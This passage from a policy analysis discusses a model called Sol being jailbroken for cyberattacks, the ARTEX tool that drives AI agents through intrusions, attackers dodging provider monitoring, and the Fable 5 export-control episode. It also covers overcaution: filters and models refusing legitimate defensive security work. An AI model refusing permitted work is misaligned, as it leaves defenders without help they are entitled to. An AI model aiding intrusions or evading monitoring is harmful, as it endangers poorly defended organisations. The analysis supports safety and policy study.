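Between August and October, OpenAI disclosed misuse cases that reached the news, and most of them concerned deception. They included the Cambodian scams, the Russian accounts, and the Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns that Antoniuk (2026) described in October in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. None involved someone jailbreaking Sol to hack a computer system.

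OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so these reports cover only the misuse that the company found and was willing to discuss.

#### ARTEX

The best-documented AI attacks since Sol's launch used ARTEX, a program that directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in. A developer published it in July as a tool for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so each user connects one, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

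In November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces much of the alert. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, the attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. In some ARTEX intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

ARTEX works with OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, but the FBI reported in an alert that Chinese models were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies of the tool that researchers analysed. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable enough and fairly cheap, and had no observable guardrails against this work. The alert does not mention Sol.

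The attackers' preference is some evidence that safeguards on American models discourage misuse, although the lower price may explain much of it. An attacker who can't use Sol will use the best available alternative, so a jailbreak of Sol adds only the risk that comes from the difference between the two.

That difference may have shrunk quickly. In July, AISI found that the best downloadable models matched the leading models of about four months earlier on its cyber tests. If the gap stayed the same, attackers would have had a downloadable model roughly as capable as Sol by November. They could have used it without an account that could be banned or a company monitoring what they did.

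The FBI's description of ARTEX also complicates OpenAI's distinction between hardened and unhardened targets. ARTEX is good at finding systems that get less attention than an organisation's main products, such as supplier portals and old services. A bank may defend its central systems well and still have weak points like these.

The attacks are noisy, which should help defenders, but they happen so fast that defenders have little time to respond. Sol's poor evasion score may therefore be less reassuring than it looks, because an intruder who finishes within three hours doesn't need to stay hidden for weeks.

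On 5 December, the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to automated AI attacks in general. Constantin (2026) reported in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the campaigns had targeted governments, law enforcement and critical infrastructure since at least October. The FBI named no victims. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

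#### Incidents involving other models or no known jailbreak

On 22 June, four days before OpenAI opened its preview of Sol, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that a novice had breached 14 companies with the help of those two products. Sol played no part, but the case is one of the closest matches to OpenAI's concern about less skilled attackers. It suggests that commercial models were already useful to an unskilled attacker, despite their safeguards.

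Skilled people have achieved more. In September, researchers used Claude Opus 5 to reach OpenAI's internal systems in under 72 hours, according to *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026). OpenAI has strong reasons to protect itself, so neglected networks may not be the only ones at risk. But the researchers brought their own expertise and used another company's model, so we can learn little about Sol from this case.

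Two other reports do not show that anyone misused Sol. *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) described a further campaign in September, but a link to OpenAI agents does not establish that they ran on Sol or that an outsider had jailbroken them. *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the operatives used AI, but it could have been any of many models.

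The Hugging Face intrusion came from OpenAI's own tests with some safeguards switched off, so Sol's part in it was not misuse by an outsider either.

#### How much the lack of a confirmed case shows

No public claim of a working cyber jailbreak for the released version of Sol has turned up, but this is only weak evidence that attackers have failed to find one. The victim of an intrusion sees network traffic and altered files, which rarely reveal which model the attacker used. OpenAI can see what its users ask, but it can report only the misuse it notices.

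Several cases could easily stay out of public view. Suppose each successful misuse of Sol had a 10% chance of becoming public by December, independently of the others. With five cases, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. With 50 cases, it would be about 0.5%. The lack of public reports is therefore much better evidence against widespread misuse than against a few careful attackers.

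### Independent assessments

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, is worried about AI attacks in general. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), he argued that every group of attackers can now be assumed to use AI and benefit from it. He expects criminals to favour attacks too fast for defenders to respond to. His example was a financially motivated group that used a system of AI agents to steal thousands of login details in under six hours.

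Hultquist was not assessing Sol, and Google sells competing models. His group also found evidence that attackers take monitoring seriously. It suspects that a China-linked group broke into cloud systems to run a downloadable model there, where an AI provider could not see its activity. Monitoring by AI companies seems to bother some capable attackers enough that they avoid it, but they can do so without a jailbreak.

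Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was less worried about Sol. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026), he guessed that OpenAI's layered defence was "robust for now" in practice. He argued that severe harm takes many steps, so safeguards can prevent most of it if they stop an attacker from combining those steps. An attacker who gets help with only some steps still has to do a substantial part of the work. He also thought Sol could not carry out the most dangerous attacks and that defenders would benefit from having it soon.

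Even then, Mowshowitz doubted that jailbreaks divide neatly into universal ones and ones that work for a single turn, since a jailbreak might cover a broad set of tasks without being universal. A single turn can also last for hours or days when the model is working as an agent, so an attacker might need only a few successful jailbreaks to get a great deal done. This weakens OpenAI's argument that needing a new jailbreak for each turn makes an attack prohibitively expensive.

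He was writing about the June preview card, before OpenAI published AISI's finding. AISI's jailbreaks allowed long tasks, so they undermine his hope that the safeguards would keep the steps apart, at least against expert testers with inside access.

His view of Sol's limits has held up better. He placed Sol's cyber ability about a third of the way from GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Mythos. That seems low given AISI's result for The Last Ones, where Sol did at least as well as Mythos 5. But Sol's failure to build a full-chain exploit supports his belief that it could not complete the hardest attacks by itself. If he is right, a jailbreak would put small, badly defended organisations at greater risk well before it made any of OpenAI's three catastrophes likely.

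## What does the finding imply for releasing models behind refusals?

OpenAI released Sol to everyone in July and relied on refusals, filters and account checks to block its most dangerous uses. AISI's jailbreaks are a reason to doubt that approach, but they don't prove it wrong. A release can make sense even if the safeguards sometimes fail, and the alternatives have drawbacks too.

### The argument and its premises

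The argument against relying on such safeguards runs as follows:

1. Sol has an ability that could do serious harm in the wrong hands.
2. Skilled testers can bypass its safeguards within hours.
3. Some people who would misuse the ability can do what the testers did, perhaps more slowly, or can get a jailbreak from someone else.
4. Therefore, anyone assessing the risks of the release should assume that some users will obtain the ability.

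Sol's ability is clearly dangerous to poorly defended networks. There is weaker evidence that it could cause the catastrophes in OpenAI's threat model, because Sol failed most of the hardest tasks it was tested on. A risk assessment should therefore specify which ability users might obtain, since the evidence that Sol can break into a neglected company network is much stronger than the evidence that it can shut down an electricity grid.

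AISI's testers had inside information, and outsiders would probably need weeks or months to find a jailbreak. OpenAI keeps a model on sale for longer than that, so outsiders would still have time to find one. Refusals could still stop attackers if OpenAI fixed jailbreaks faster than attackers could find them, but AISI expected to keep finding more.

OpenAI accepts much of this, since it thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. The main disagreement is over what to do about it. Safeguards that fail for some users may still stop most of them, so the existence of jailbreaks doesn't imply that the release should be judged as though Sol had no safeguards. How much the safeguards help depends on the kind of harm.

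Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and its safeguards have a 99% chance of stopping each of them, independently. About ten will get through. If the harm grows with the number of successful attackers, as it does with break-ins at small companies, the safeguards have prevented roughly 99% of it. But if one success is enough for a catastrophe, the safeguards prevent it only by stopping everyone, and the chance of that is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

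This example overstates the benefit of the safeguards, because the people who get past them are likely to be the most skilled, and each can do more damage than an average attacker. Still, it shows that imperfect safeguards can greatly reduce the number of small attacks, though they are poor protection against harm that one person could cause with a single attack. Sol's main danger is a large number of small attacks, so OpenAI had a better case for releasing it behind filters than it would have for a model that could defeat strong defences by itself.

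### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. In the July system card, OpenAI wrote that even if an attacker completes one step, the "safeguards will still stop the model from allowing severe harm". The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, so one technique could get past the barriers at many steps. Attackers would still face account reviews, but AISI's success is little evidence of how well those work, because its testers had permission to attack.

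OpenAI also relies on fixing jailbreaks quickly, through continued testing and a rapid response team. How much this helps depends on how soon OpenAI notices a jailbreak. If attackers need ten weeks to find each one and OpenAI closes it after two weeks of use, attackers have a working jailbreak about 17% of the time. If OpenAI takes ten weeks to notice, that rises to 50%. But a good jailbreak gets past the same monitors that are supposed to alert OpenAI to it.

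The most important part of the reply does not depend on the safeguards. OpenAI judged that broad access to cyber abilities with both good and bad uses was "currently a net positive", because defenders gained more from it than attackers did. It reasoned that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets without help. If that is right, the benefits of broad access can outweigh the harm from an occasional jailbreak.

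OpenAI did not publish an estimate of either side of this balance, and its reasoning does not account for attacks on weak targets. Defenders also benefit later than attackers, who can use an exploit as soon as it works, because a newly found flaw stays dangerous until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it.

The benefits and the harms may also fall on different people. A large bank can have a team use Sol, while a dentist's surgery with an old server probably can't, and the surgery is the easier target. Security companies could narrow that gap. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI let companies including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build its models into their products and services, so a small firm could benefit without using Sol itself.

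OpenAI says that defenders "currently" have the advantage, and it expects that advantage to shrink as models get better at attacking. Its argument therefore supported releasing Sol in July but may not support releasing a stronger model later.

### Why stricter filters also burden defenders

Blocking more requests in response to AISI's finding would also block some defenders, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Both read the code, guess where it might fail, trigger the fault and check whether someone could use it to gain control. The defender then writes a fix, while the attacker breaks in. Security professionals call the shared work dual-use, and a request for help with it often doesn't show which of them is asking.

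Even a demonstration exploit has a defensive purpose. A company with 300 known flaws cannot repair them all on the same day, but if it has proof that five are exploitable, it can repair those first. With the usual safeguards on, Sol completed only 5% of requests for such proof.

Tightening a filter can block many more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Suppose users make 10,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that stops 80% of the attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's will block 80 harmful requests and 495 legitimate ones. Tightened to stop 95% and 15%, it will block 95 harmful requests and 1,485 legitimate ones, which is 66 more legitimate requests blocked for each additional harmful one. These rates are invented, but the pattern is common when honest users greatly outnumber attackers.

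Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and an unknown share of the increase may be legitimate work. OpenAI lets ChatGPT and Codex users easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which reduces the inconvenience but gives them weaker help.

Anthropic makes the same trade-off more explicitly with Fable 5, a model it released in June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block on purpose. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers then gets answers only to requests in that band, not to dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

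A wide margin is a sensible defence against narrow jailbreaks, but it does much less against a universal one, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. The margin therefore hinders defenders every day and still leaves them unprotected from the kind of jailbreak that AISI found in Sol. Axios reported that by August, defenders were meeting high refusal rates from leading models in general.

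### The US government's intervention over Fable 5

Fable 5 is also the closest thing to a test of how a government reacts when someone bypasses a released model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

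On 12 June, the US government put export controls on both models. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), who was monitoring access with a script, lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time that day.

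The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. In a statement that night, which Willison quotes, Anthropic described the evidence as verbal and the jailbreak as narrow and not universal.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the report had exposed routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. The company was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others with the report could check its account.

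Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

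#### Did the government treat Sol differently?

Sol's release overlapped with this dispute. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch. At the government's request, it began with a limited preview, which lasted thirteen days. On 9 July, OpenAI released Sol to the public and disclosed AISI's universal jailbreaks. Less than a month earlier, the government had taken a rival model away from its users over a narrow jailbreak.

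Anthropic had already argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak sets a standard that would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to the whole industry. Its statement, quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, was not about Sol, but AISI's results for Sol support the prediction. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which by that standard would have justified holding Sol back.

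Anthropic has proposed criteria for rating jailbreaks in a draft it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The ratings below roughly apply those criteria to what the companies have published, to make the comparison easier.

| Criterion | Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 | AISI's jailbreaks of Sol |
|---|---|---|
| How far it takes a user beyond existing tools | Low, if weaker models could do the same | Higher, since Sol could complete long tasks with little apparent loss of ability |
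| How many kinds of attack it works for | Few | Many |
| How little effort it takes to turn into an attack | Not clear | Not clear |
| How easily others could obtain it | Not clear | Not easily, since expert testers developed it with inside information |

AISI's jailbreaks look more serious on the criteria that can be compared, but there are possible reasons for treating the two models differently. Fable 5 was already in public use, whereas AISI attacked Sol before its public release and OpenAI had a chance to work on fixes. Officials may also have worried less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about the capabilities behind the safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 might expose that ability.

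The test results weaken this last reason. Sol did at least as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated company network, though it scored somewhat lower on one exploit benchmark. If Mythos 5's ability was alarming behind imperfect filters, Sol's should have been nearly as alarming.

The government may also have doubted that Anthropic would cooperate. *Fable 5 is back* (2026), a blog post, cites a Tom's Hardware report in which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls. Anthropic says it moved quickly to address the bypass. Both accounts could be true if they describe different days, but Sacks's claim is secondhand and weak evidence for either side.

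It is also unclear what US officials knew about Sol. OpenAI did not report whether they had seen AISI's results before 9 July. If they had not, the difference in treatment would reflect a lack of information rather than a double standard.

It is therefore fair to criticise the rules as inconsistent, but favouritism is unproven. The government intervened with Sol too, and the public waited almost two weeks for the model at its request. But nobody could have predicted from the two sets of jailbreaks which model the government would switch off. Anthropic similarly wrote that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

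The episode also shows that the government could restrict who used Fable 5 but could not require a specific repair while the rest of the service continued. As a result, defenders lost access to the model along with everyone else.

### Trusted access

If nobody can tell a defender's request from an attacker's, a developer can instead try to identify who sent it. OpenAI does this through its trusted access scheme, which it expanded into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders access to Sol without the system-level cyber guardrails. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with extra training for security work.

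Blue restores most ordinary defensive work. OpenAI later reported that Sol with Blue completed every task in a test of finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Red is for requests that Sol itself refuses even without the filters. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the test of advanced requests, compared with 1.5% for standard Sol. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model, completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals.

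The gap between 1.5% and 95.0% measures willingness rather than skill. The two models were much closer on OpenAI's tests of skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, but Sol with Blue access did best on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also did better in a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports.

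Keeping GPT-5.6-Cyber private is not enough to keep its abilities from the public, because most of what makes that model useful is already in Sol, behind refusals. A jailbreak that reliably overcame those refusals could give a member of the public much of what Red gives a vetted researcher.

Trusted access therefore does not directly address AISI's finding, but it makes strict public filters more tolerable. If defenders can apply for an exemption, OpenAI can block more requests from everyone else with less harm to security.

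The exemption creates its own risks. A criminal who steals a trusted account needs no jailbreak for the work that account allows. OpenAI verifies identities, monitors use, requires legal declarations from users and has required hardware security keys for individual accounts since September. It also restricts access in countries it considers high-risk, which will exclude some honest defenders there. A model with fewer safeguards may also cause problems when no criminal is involved, as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI advises customers to run such work in isolated environments without access to the open internet.

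### Delay, and a head start for defenders

Withholding a model from the public is the only option that eliminates the risk of public jailbreaks, but it also takes away the most benefits. Sol's cyber skills are in the same model that writes software, answers questions and does office work, so the public would lose all of those uses to avoid a danger from a small share of users.

A temporary delay has smaller drawbacks, but it is useful only if somebody uses the time. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, limit how much time there is. Once such a model is public, its developer cannot monitor it, ban a user or take it back. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

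The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short security tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only about as far as a model released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. The longer lag may be the better estimate for whole attacks, though it is based on fewer tests.

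If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one would match Sol between early November 2026 and early February 2027, counting from Sol's public release. This projection may be too early. AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April. AISI and CAISI also found in a joint test that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released a week after Sol, performed significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes that result as consistent with AISI's range.

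Attackers have other reasons to prefer such models. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt at its cyber ranges at about $85 for two older Claude models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which did much worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

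So even perfect safeguards on Sol would have delayed misuse of such abilities by only some months. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same protections. Delaying a model's release shortens that time if defenders have to wait too. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model will come out six months after a closed model is ready, whatever the closed model's developer does. If the developer holds the model back from everyone for two months, defenders have only four months with it. If the developer gives it to defenders at once and makes only the public wait, defenders have all six months, and the public cannot misuse the model for the first two.

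The open-weight model's arrival date may not be fixed. If its developers learn partly from the outputs of closed models, delaying a closed model's release would slow them down too. But defenders would benefit from a head start either way, and a delay without one might even do harm.

Sol's limited preview gave defenders a head start of thirteen days, which is long enough to search some important software but short for repairing the flaws they find. OpenAI's later use of GPT-5.6-Cyber shows how large a backlog of repairs a model can create. By 10 August, OpenAI had used the model to find over 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could let an intruder gain greater control of a machine. It had also found at least five vulnerabilities in a mobile operating system and three critical ones in a popular database.

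OpenAI was still working with the maintainers to disclose and repair these flaws. If a team could check and fix ten a week, 400 would take about nine months, longer than AISI's upper estimate of seven. More access to Sol would not help such a team much unless Sol also sped up the repairs, and users would still have to install the fixes. A head start is therefore most valuable to organisations that can already fix flaws quickly, which are not the ones most at risk from Sol.

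### Astra and Anthropic's pause

OpenAI used most of these measures together when it released Astra, its first model with a Critical rating. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. It released the general version two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features, and that defenders would get wider access later.

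With its new safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of adversarial cyber prompts in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59.0% for Sol. OpenAI says the improvement extends to longer interactions.

OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts it considers higher-risk. In principle, this lets OpenAI refuse more dual-use work from suspicious users without refusing it from everyone. It works only if OpenAI recognises those users, and a careful attacker will try to pass as an ordinary user.

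The burden on defenders remains. With the usual safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for code proving that a flaw is exploitable, about half of Sol's rate. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. GPT-6 Luna, a small model that followed in September, refused 87.5% of the adversarial cyber prompts, but OpenAI warned that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A high refusal score therefore doesn't necessarily show better judgement.

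These results weaken the argument that safeguards fail within hours, at least for newer models. But OpenAI's safeguards chapter for Astra reports no round of jailbreak testing by AISI, so there is no published result to compare with the institute's finding for Sol. The stakes have also risen, because even one successful attacker may be too many for a model that can attack well-protected systems. In the earlier example with 1,000 attackers, raising the probability of stopping each one from 99% to 99.9% would cut the expected number who succeed from ten to about one, but the chance that at least one succeeds would still be 63%.

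Anthropic took a more cautious course. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on what developers do. He writes that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack depends on its safeguards and on how the developer tests them.

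Anthropic earns money by selling models and had called Fable 5's safeguards the strongest it had ever applied, so its pause suggests that it doubts whether protections of that standard are enough for what comes next. The pause does not show that OpenAI was wrong to release Sol, which was weaker than Astra and mainly a danger to poorly defended networks.

A pause by one company also has a limited effect on attackers, who can use a competitor's model or wait for an open-weight one. A pause would help most if Anthropic gave defenders its new models in the meantime and set a test for its safeguards that outsiders could check. A reasonable test would be that expert testers, working for weeks on the final version after the last fix, fail to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI has not published such a result for Sol.
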